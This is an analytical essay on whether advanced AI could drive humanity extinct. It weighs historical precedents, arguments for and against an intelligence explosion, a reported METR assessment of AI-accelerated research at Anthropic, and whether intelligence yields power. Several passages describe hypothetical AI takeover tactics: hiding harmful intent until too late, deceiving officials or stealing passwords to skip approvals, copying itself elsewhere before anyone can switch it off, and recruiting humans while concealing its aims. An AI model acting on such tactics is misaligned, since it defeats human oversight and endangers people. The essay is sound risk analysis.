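The damage an asteroid does depends largely on chance. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* estimates that the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had only about a 13 per cent chance of causing a mass extinction, because the outcome depended on where it landed. After the impact, nothing targeted the animals that survived in burrows, and sunlight returned once the dust had settled.

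Germs are a partial exception because they evolve. A bacterium can become resistant to a drug, but natural selection favours the strains that spread best now, whether or not a few isolated communities escape. A disease may also run out of hosts as people die or keep apart. Infection contributed to only 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, according to figures in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins.

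Unlike a drought, which could kill most of the animals on an island, an intelligent agent can look for survivors and predict what they will do next. When conservationists were removing goats from islands in the Galápagos, the last ones were hard to find, so hunters fitted some captured goats with radio collars and released them. Because goats seek company, the collared ones led the hunters to the hidden herds.

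A superintelligence that wanted people dead might find bunkers and remote settlements, and could prepare for human defences before anyone used them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a model with three layers of defence against extinction: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it grows, and being resilient enough for some people to survive it. An agent could look for ways around all three layers, for example by appearing harmless until it was too late for prevention, whereas an asteroid would not change course to avoid a spacecraft sent to deflect it.

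The agent might not need to search for survivors if it took over their habitat. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the example of a system that alters the environment on a large scale because it is indifferent to human survival. People in bunkers could wait out the winter after an asteroid impact, but waiting would not help them if machines kept the land and air in a state that suited only machines. Mindless replicators could also take over a habitat, but they could not plan around a defence they had never encountered.

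An adaptive agent could be less dangerous than an asteroid in some ways. It might respond to persuasion or threats, strike a bargain, or decide that people were worth keeping. It might also depend on power stations and factories that a global disaster would wreck. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that, if a powerful agent wanted people gone, isolation would protect them much less than it would from a volcano or a plague.

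### Neanderthals, mammoths and oxygen

The spread of our species is the nearest precedent for the arrival of a more capable agent. Neanderthals were the main human species in Europe and western Asia until modern humans arrived, and they probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* lists four kinds of explanation, which may all be partly right: chance events in small populations, environmental changes, competition with modern humans, and interbreeding with them.

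Climate change alone seems insufficient to explain the Neanderthals' extinction. The area with a suitable climate for them shrank, but *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* finds that it had fallen to similar lows at least twice before, and they survived. There is no good evidence that modern humans waged war on them. The two species hunted some of the same animals, and *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* suggests that the presence of modern humans may have kept a scattered Neanderthal population out of the best territory. If so, a species can die out alongside a rival that never tried to destroy it.

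The extinction of the Neanderthals is weaker support for fears about AI than it may seem. Nobody knows whether modern humans were much more intelligent than Neanderthals, or whether intelligence decided the outcome. Machines would not compete with humans for food, though they might compete for land and energy. The Neanderthals were few and scattered, while there are more than 8 billion people today. Most living people also have some Neanderthal ancestry because the two species interbred, and nothing comparable could happen with computers unless people merged with them.

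The extinction of large animals is better documented. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived to the year 1000. Mammoths and giant ground sloths disappeared, but few small mammals on the continents did. Losses were mildest in Africa and southern Asia, perhaps because animals there had evolved alongside humans and were warier of them. Large animals breed slowly, so hunters can wipe out a population by killing only a few more each year than births replace.

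Researchers still dispute how much humans contributed to these extinctions. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared losses country by country and linked them to humans. Svenning and colleagues also find little support for climate as a major cause. Hatfield and colleagues are more cautious, saying researchers still debate how much climate contributed, especially for individual species. But the losses followed humans across so much of the world that people very likely played a large part.

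If early humans drove large animals extinct, they probably didn't know the scale of what they were doing. In Australia the large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived, according to *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, and no hunter could have noticed a change that slow. On Pacific islands, human settlement led to the extinction of an estimated 1,000 bird species, partly because rats that came with the settlers raided nests. These cases make it more believable that a capable newcomer could cause extinctions as a side effect.

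The extinctions of large mammals caused by human hunting don't show that a singularity would end humanity. Elephants and rhinoceroses have survived tens of thousands of years of hunting, and people have begun to reverse some of the damage. Svenning and colleagues report that the number of European bison has grown by more than 16,000 per cent since the early 1960s. The hunted animals also could not understand the threat or organise against it, and they had no part in creating the humans who hunted them, whereas people have at least some influence over the goals of the machines they build.

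The Great Oxidation Event is a different kind of precedent, in which living things transformed the planet with their waste. The early atmosphere held almost no free oxygen. Cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes, released oxygen as a by-product, and about 2.4 billion years ago it began to build up in the air. Oxygen was poisonous to many microbes that had evolved without it. It also reacted with methane, a greenhouse gas, and the loss of methane probably helped bring on a series of ice ages.

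Microbes leave few fossils that scientists can tell apart, so nobody knows what share of species died. Microbes that could not tolerate oxygen survived in places it did not reach, such as deep mud, and similar microbes now live in the guts of animals. Other organisms evolved ways to use oxygen to get more energy from their food, and animals could not exist without it.

Machines could also make the planet uninhabitable as a by-product of their industry. But oxygen built up over hundreds of millions of years, partly because oceans and rocks absorbed so much of it, and life had time to adapt. Industrial machines might change the planet within decades, far too fast for humans to evolve a tolerance. Unlike the microbes that produced the oxygen, however, people could see the change coming and might be able to stop it. If they failed, microbes deep underground would probably outlive them, so human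 extinction would still be much easier to cause than the end of biological life.

### Reasoning about an event without precedent

Insurers price the risk of house fires by counting past fires. There are no past superintelligences to count, so a sceptic may say that there is no base rate and that any probability of extinction is just an opinion expressed as a number. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins largely accept this. They write that for entirely new dangers, researchers have to rely mainly on the subjective judgement of experts and "fumble in the dark".

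The sceptic can add that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. It is still some evidence, as the natural limit is, because humanity would probably not have survived if many of those dangers had each carried a high risk. But we can infer very little from those particular dangers about a machine that nobody had built.

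The usual reply is that the absence of a precedent is not evidence of safety. Every extinct species had survived all earlier threats before it died out. No atomic bomb had destroyed a city before August 1945, so a forecaster who relied on that record would have seen no danger to Hiroshima.

That reply is correct, but it only removes a reason for comfort without giving a reason for alarm, because it applies equally to any new machine. Particle colliders were also new, and some people feared they might create a black hole or otherwise destroy the Earth. But physicists could point out that cosmic rays often collide at much higher energies in nature, and the Earth is still here. There is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligence, unless the arrival of humans counts.

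Any estimate that starts from history depends heavily on which past events AI is compared with. If AI belongs with other human inventions, the record is reassuring, since people have invented thousands of things and none has wiped them out. The record is bad for whoever was there before if AI belongs instead with the arrival of more capable species. AI resembles both in some ways, and counting past disasters can't show which comparison is right. People who disagree about it have to argue about what the machines could do and what goals they would have.

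## Whether machine intelligence would grow explosively

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the steps that Good had skipped in arguing for an intelligence explosion. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

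1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument could succeed even if the growth did not look like an explosion to the people living through it.

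Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to build a working imitation of it. Evolution produced human intelligence without aiming at it, so engineers who aim at it should be able to produce it too. Neither reason requires the machine to be conscious, because Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the method to get a mind far beyond their own. Chalmers expects AI to come from a method that engineers can extend, for instance by using faster hardware or a better learning algorithm.

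The third premise introduces the explosion, and it relies on Good's loop of machines designing better machines. Chalmers needs each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose instead that a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could design a successor only 5 per cent more intelligent than itself, that the successor could manage only 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever, but the total gain would level off at a little over 20 per cent.

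Chalmers thinks returns would probably not shrink like this. He points out that Alan Turing's brain differed only slightly from an average one, yet Turing helped invent the computer, while most people invent nothing important. This is some evidence that a small gain in ability can matter a lot, but weaker evidence that the gains would stay large over dozens of rounds.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, shortages of resources, lack of interest, and deliberate prevention. He separately considers whether intelligence has an upper limit, whether people might be unable to reach the point where the process takes off, and whether returns might diminish, since any of these would make a premise false. He also considers whether machines might get better at designing machines without improving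 at much else. Deliberate prevention is a realistic possibility. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked the whole industry to slow down. If companies and governments did stop AI development, AI++ might never exist even if Chalmers's argument is sound.

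### The arithmetic of an explosion

A simple model shows the difference between fast growth and an explosion. Suppose the first doubling of machine capability takes time T, and each later doubling takes f times as long as the one before. The doublings then take T, fT, f²T and so on. If f is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, T/(1 − f).

With T at 12 months and f at 0.7, the second doubling takes 8.4 months and the third about 5.9. The full infinite series of doublings takes 12/0.3, or 40 months. The first ten, which multiply capability about a thousandfold, take nearly 39 of those months, and the eleventh takes about ten days. The table shows other values of f, with T at 12 months.

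| f | 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 0.7 | 39 months | 40 months | 40 months |
| 0.9 | 78 months | 105 months | 120 months |
| 1 | 120 months | 240 months | No limit |
| 1.1 | 191 months | 687 months | No limit |

When f is exactly 1, capability grows exponentially, as computer chips did for decades, and there is no date by which all the doublings have happened. When f is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Even so, capability grows a thousandfold in 16 years when f is 1.1, so machines could still become far more intelligent than people without an explosion.

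No real machine could become infinitely capable in month 40, so f cannot stay below 1 forever. The dispute is over whether f would fall below 1 and, if so, how many doublings would happen before it rose back to at least 1.

The value of f depends on how much a doubling of capability speeds up research and how much more research the next doubling requires. If research goes 1.5 times as fast but the next doubling requires 1.05 times as much of it, f is 1.05/1.5, or 0.7. If the next doubling instead requires 1.5 times as much research, f is 1 and the explosion doesn't happen.

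When thinking speeds up, research speeds up by less, because researchers also have to run experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a standard economic formula in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. A company with a fixed supply of chips would need four times the labour to double its pace, and nine times to triple it.

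The model also does not define a doubling of capability, and there is no agreed unit of general intelligence. Doubling could mean handling tasks twice as long as the previous machine could, or needing half the computing power for the same test score, and f could be below 1 on one of these measures and above 1 on the other.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and limits

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes the most thorough case against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad begins by arguing that sustained, accelerating growth in general intelligence would be so extraordinary that people who predict it need to give strong evidence. He thinks they have mostly offered short, informal arguments.

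His first specific objection is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The pace of doubling stayed steady only because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

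Bloom's figure also gives a rough idea of how much AI would have to speed up research. Density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling needed about 15 per cent more research effort than the one before. If AI research were like chip research, and each doubling of AI capability sped up the research by more than 15 per cent, f would be below 1. A speed-up of that size is not implausible. But nobody knows whether AI research gets harder at the same rate as chip design, and it could get harder much faster once researchers have used up the obvious ideas.

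Thorstad's second objection concerns bottlenecks. If half of a project consists of waiting for experiments, doing the other half instantly only doubles the speed of the whole. Luuk (2026) models this with a small simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. An agent tests ideas one at a time. With probability β it chooses the most useful idea available, and otherwise it chooses at random from a pool in which a fraction r of the ideas are useful. Its chance of choosing a useful idea is therefore β + (1 − β)r. However rare useful ideas are, a perfect chooser (β = 1) can find them at most ten times as fast as an agent with β = 0.1. Choosing better also does not shorten the tests themselves. The perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish in a slow physical setting and 9.4 in a digital one.

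The ceiling of ten follows largely from Luuk's definition of intelligence as skill in choosing among ideas already on a list. A more intelligent researcher might also think of ideas that aren't on the list, or find a way to test them with fewer resources. Most AI research is also digital, and Luuk accepts that this weakens the bottleneck. The bottleneck remains, however, because a large training run can occupy a data centre for months and a company can't run more experiments than its chips allow. AI could still make progress by learning more from each experiment, but that alone might not be enough to keep f below 1 for long.

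The third objection is that physical limits must eventually stop growth in computing. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and chip factories and power stations are expensive and slow to build. Defenders of an intelligence explosion usually reply that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on far less power than a data centre uses, and nothing suggests that evolution reached the maximum possible intelligence. I think this reply answers the claim that machines can't surpass people, but it is less successful against Thorstad, who argues against growth continuing far past the human level, because it doesn't show how far away the limit is.

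Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake" in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. Neuroscientists keep discovering more detail to explain, so their understanding of the brain does not accelerate just because computers get faster. Allen and Greaves thought that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought, and that this was a long way off.

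Ray Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the genome that specifies it contains a limited amount of information. A better reply is that engineers later trained language models on huge amounts of text without first working out how people think, so the brake on neuroscience did not hold AI back much. AI research may still have its own brake if each improvement makes the next system harder to understand and debug, but that is an argument about the value of f, not a separate obstacle.

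The last common objection is that explosive growth tends to turn into an S-curve. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run out of food, and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, gives a reason to expect this in AI. The length of the tasks that models could complete was then growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The essay attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning. Companies had been spending very little on it, so they could increase that spending quickly at first, but not once it made up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. The essay therefore expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027.

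Nobody can tell from the early part of an S-curve where the bend will come. It could come below the human level or far above it. Technologies also tend to follow one S-curve after another, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. The objection is a good reason to doubt that growth would continue forever, but an explosion that lasted only ten doublings would be enough to transform the world.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

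Until recently there was little outside evidence about whether AI was speeding up its own development. On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

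METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as estimating that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that the company had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

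The estimate changes a good deal with the method:

| Way of estimating | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper. Or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

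METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up came from AI, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast* describes some of the evidence that METR could publish. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted. The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

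Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and a faster employee does not make a whole company faster by the same factor. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, finds the number more plausible than it looks. She reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress without more compute, it must have doubled or tripled the pace at which better methods are discovered. Under her square-root formula, that takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that the labour multiple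 is now about ten.

At this stage, AI was mostly assisting people rather than replacing them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that in METR's view AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". However, METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more details came in.

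Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement about the cause of the speed-up and the lack of bottlenecks, the two findings that matter most to whether an explosion would happen.

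The philosopher Toby Ord questioned the test scores. According to Rodriguez, Ord argued that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump brings the acceleration down to about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the comparison with other companies against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. The AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and said he had been seriously wrong.

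A more basic doubt is whether progress on tests carries over to ordinary work. METR's finding covers only "well-specified tasks", whose answers a computer can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that research inside a company is much messier. He cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026, when the length of real tasks that its AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. These data come from a different company and cover only a few months, so they don't contradict METR directly, but they suggest that a doubled rate of progress on tests could mean a smaller change in practice.

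Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. In August the company said it had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market launch, that it has crossed its threshold.

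An explosion requires the pace of growth to keep rising, so a doubled pace is not yet an explosion, even if METR is right about everything. If doublings that used to take 12 months now take six and continue to take six, f is 1 again and growth is exponential at a higher speed. METR thinks the pace may still be rising, and Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. But a single change in the trend, with a year of data after it, is not enough to measure f.

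### What the new evidence overtakes

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi argued that the intelligence explosion remained pure speculation. He wrote that no system had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement and that people had conceived every major design advance. He found no inflection point in the record of progress. He also pointed out that annual research spending had risen from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6.

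METR's assessment supersedes El Louadi's claim that there is no inflection point, at least for one company and on well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April. El Louadi's graph could hardly have shown this acceleration, because he calculated his line of "observed" progress from the growth of computing power and a fixed formula. His figures for MMLU are also poor evidence of diminishing returns, because gains on any test have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent. His view that progress depended entirely on how much computing power people supplied doesn't fit METR's finding that compute growth did not cause the speed-up.

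His claim about autonomy still stands. In October 2026, the mathematician Klainerman made a more careful version of it in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* He accepted that some AI systems improve parts of the machinery they run on. AlphaEvolve, for example, improves algorithms used to train its own language model. But he compared this with attempts to create life from simple chemicals, where researchers can make many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another. He expected that, for the foreseeable future, improvements that need new ideas would still come from humans.

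METR's findings don't refute Klainerman, since people were still directing the research at Anthropic. But his analogy works less well for AI than for chemistry, because a half-built cell does nothing, while AI research already works as a whole and companies can hand it over to machines one task at a time. Research could also keep speeding up while people remained involved, so the lack of full autonomy doesn't rule out an explosion.

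Klainerman also asks what score a machine could have optimised to discover calculus or general relativity. This is a strong point about science in general, but AI research is an easier case because researchers can often test a new idea by training a model with it and seeing whether the model improves. Such tests may not be enough if further progress needs a completely new conception of intelligence, and neither Klainerman nor his opponents can show whether it needs one.

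### Explosions without extinction, and extinction without an explosion

An intelligence explosion would not be enough on its own to cause human extinction. Luuk lists six conditions for a rapid rise in intelligence to end in catastrophe, and the existence of a superintelligent machine is only the first. The machine would also need the relevant knowledge and enough control over the world to act on it, and it would have to use them harmfully. If any condition failed, people could survive an explosion. An explosion would mainly reduce the time they had to notice and correct a problem. With T at 12 months and f at 0.7, an 11-week review like METR's, begun after the eighth doubling, would still be under way when the last doubling happened.

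An intelligence explosion is also not necessary for machines to end humanity. Machines could become far more capable than people over several decades of steady growth and then turn against them, or gradually outcompete them for land and energy as Moravec imagined. Even a machine that isn't especially intelligent could do enormous harm if people gave it enough control, for example over nuclear weapons.

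## Whether greater intelligence brings the power to end humanity

A machine far more intelligent than any person could still be harmless if it ran on a single computer with no connection to anything else. An argument that such machines would end humanity must therefore show that greater intelligence would bring power. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The link between intelligence and power falls under the first premise.

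### The case from human dominance

At the start of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares people with gorillas, which are much stronger than people but live in whatever forest people leave them. He attributes human dominance to a modest advantage in general intelligence, which led to language, technology and complex societies. If machines had a similar or larger advantage over people, human survival might depend on what the machines did.

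Humans were intelligent long before they had the power to end humanity. For most of the past 200,000 years, *Homo sapiens* lived in small groups with simple tools. Human brains have not improved much since then, but people have passed on knowledge and learned to work together in far larger numbers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that human power comes mainly from technology, and that being capable is different from being powerful.

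Bostrom could reply that gorillas had just as much time and built nothing, so a certain level of intelligence is necessary even if it isn't sufficient. A superintelligence would also have a much better start than early humans had, because it could read what people have written. But it would start without tools of its own, and most of the dispute is about how quickly it could get them.

Bostrom writes that a machine might surpass people by thinking faster, by consisting of many minds working together, or by thinking better thoughts. The first two advantages multiply, so a million copies, each working at ten times human speed, would do as much thinking as ten million people, more than the roughly nine million full-time researchers UNESCO counted worldwide in 2018. The copies could also share what they learned almost immediately and would never need to sleep.

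Better thinking might produce technology that people have not imagined. Luuk quotes Bostrom's claim that molecular nanotechnology, or an even more capable way of manufacturing, would be useful for an extremely wide range of goals. A machine with such technology would no longer need human factories.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the case most strongly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem* likewise predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win, but they compare facing one to playing chess against a much better player, where you can be confident of losing without being able to predict the moves. Real life is harder to predict than chess because nobody knows all the rules.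 An Aztec who saw Spanish ships arrive, for example, could not have guessed what guns would do.

Both comparisons depend on where each side starts. A good human player can beat the best chess program if the program starts without its queen and both rooks, and a machine with no land, factories or soldiers would also start at a large disadvantage. The Spanish defeated the Aztecs with guns, but also with the help of tens of thousands of indigenous allies and a smallpox epidemic. This history still gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares, since a small force gained power over a much larger one partly by recruiting local people. But it doesn't suggest that a technical advantage would have been enough by itself.

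### Knowledge from experiments

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker objects that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with the ability to know everything. He argues that people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, and that running an algorithm faster does not speed up those tests. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however intelligent its designer. Luuk uses Archimedes to argue similarly that even exceptional intelligence can't make up for missing knowledge that an invention depends on.

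A superintelligence could avoid some of this delay by running many experiments at once, choosing more informative ones, or finding answers in data that people have collected but not fully used. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts protein shapes that might otherwise take a laboratory months or years to work out. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures, most of which researchers had determined by experiment over several decades. Where no such collection exists, someone would have to build the laboratories and gather the data.

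Luuk separates three routes by which a superintelligence might quickly cause a catastrophe, where "quickly" means within a couple of weeks:

- A dangerous system already exists and the machine only needs to get permission to use it, or get past whoever controls it.
- Everything the machine needs to learn and do is digital, so it can experiment at the speed of a computer.
- The machine has to invent a new physical technology.

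Luuk argues that the third route would be too slow because physical tests take months or years. This is a good objection to the idea that a machine could invent a weapon in a few days, but it doesn't rule out a catastrophe that takes ten years to prepare, if people fail to notice the preparations or can't stop them.

### A trial with laboratory novices

Most of this argument concerns machines that don't exist, but researchers have tested how much AI advice helps people do physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that model making a virus in a laboratory. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models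 of the time, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

In the AI group, four people (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. This difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks, but the trial found no large benefit. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it.

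The AI group did better at parts of the work. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have made little difference or even slightly reduced the chance of success.

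The language models had done well on written tests of biology, sometimes better than experts. But they often made mistakes in one of the harder laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest one possible explanation of the results, which is that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. People who used AI more did no better in the cell-culture task.

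So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and more capable ones have appeared since. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a person starting from nothing would have to find. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a good guide to the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

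The trial partly supports Pinker, because good advice did not reliably produce physical results. It can't show what a superintelligence could do, partly because a superintelligence would not have to depend on novices. It might hire experienced scientists or control laboratory robots, and its advice might contain far fewer mistakes. But inferring a model's physical power from its high test scores requires more evidence, because the scores in this trial were poor predictors of physical results.

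### Factories, institutions and people

Knowing exactly how to make something is not enough to make it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. More than 90 per cent of its budget went on building factories and producing the material for the bombs, and only a small part on designing and making the weapons.

The philosopher Max More applied this kind of reasoning to the singularity in *Singularity Meets Economy* (1998). He argued that a superintelligence would have to work through slow human organisations to change anything physical. It would need suppliers, permits and people willing to cooperate, so it could not throw out the old rules overnight or even within a few years.

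Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general argument from the history of technology. They distinguish invention (creating a technology), innovation (turning it into useful products) and diffusion (getting people to adopt it widely). The law review site Jotwell gives the example of a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and law firms adopting the tool in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators move slowly. They expect AI to change the world much as electricity did.

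The reply *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies such as electricity, which never formed plans of its own. The usual pace of adoption is a poor guide to how fast a machine trying to take control could act, because it would not wait for safety reviews like those in hospitals. It would still need equipment, so that part of the argument from slow diffusion holds.

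People might also hand control to machines voluntarily. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that Narayanan seems to expect AI, rather than the chief executive, to make most of the decisions at a company like Apple. If that became common, machines would direct factories and employ people without having seized control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to keep supervising such systems, but how reassuring that is depends heavily on whether the supervision would be real or a formality.

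A machine without factories could also persuade people who have them to help. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who could not build an atomic bomb himself, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed, and it helped start the American programme. Roosevelt had his own reason to listen, since he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. A superintelligence that needed human help would probably look for similar opportunities, offering people something they wanted or hiding what the work was for. Companies already build data centres and robots for profit, so a machine might not need to persuade them much.

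Some human institutions deliberately make people wait for approval. In Luuk's simulation, an agent that was very good at choosing ideas finished a digital task 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When the task included steps that required authorisation, it was only 2.8 times as fast, since both agents had to wait for permission. This result assumes that no agent can avoid the wait. Greater intelligence might help an agent avoid it by deceiving an official or stealing a password, and that agent would keep more of its advantage.

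The simplest protection would be to turn the machine off. A column in Scientific American quotes Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, asking whether people wouldn't notice a dangerous machine and switch it off. They probably would if it revealed its intentions while it was still running in one place. A more careful machine would behave well until it had copies elsewhere, or until people depended on it so much that switching it off would do serious damage.

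A machine that depended on people would also have a reason to keep them alive. In one of the optimistic arguments that Koçak and colleagues collected, a speaker reasoned that superintelligence will arrive before machines can maintain themselves. If such a machine caused civilisation to collapse, it would lose its electricity and its parts would wear out, so it would stop working while some humans survived. This is one of the best arguments against an early extinction, but the machine's dependence gives people no lasting protection, because it could wait until robots could run the power stations and make replacement parts.

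### RAND's three routes to extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that has long studied nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, the scientist Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

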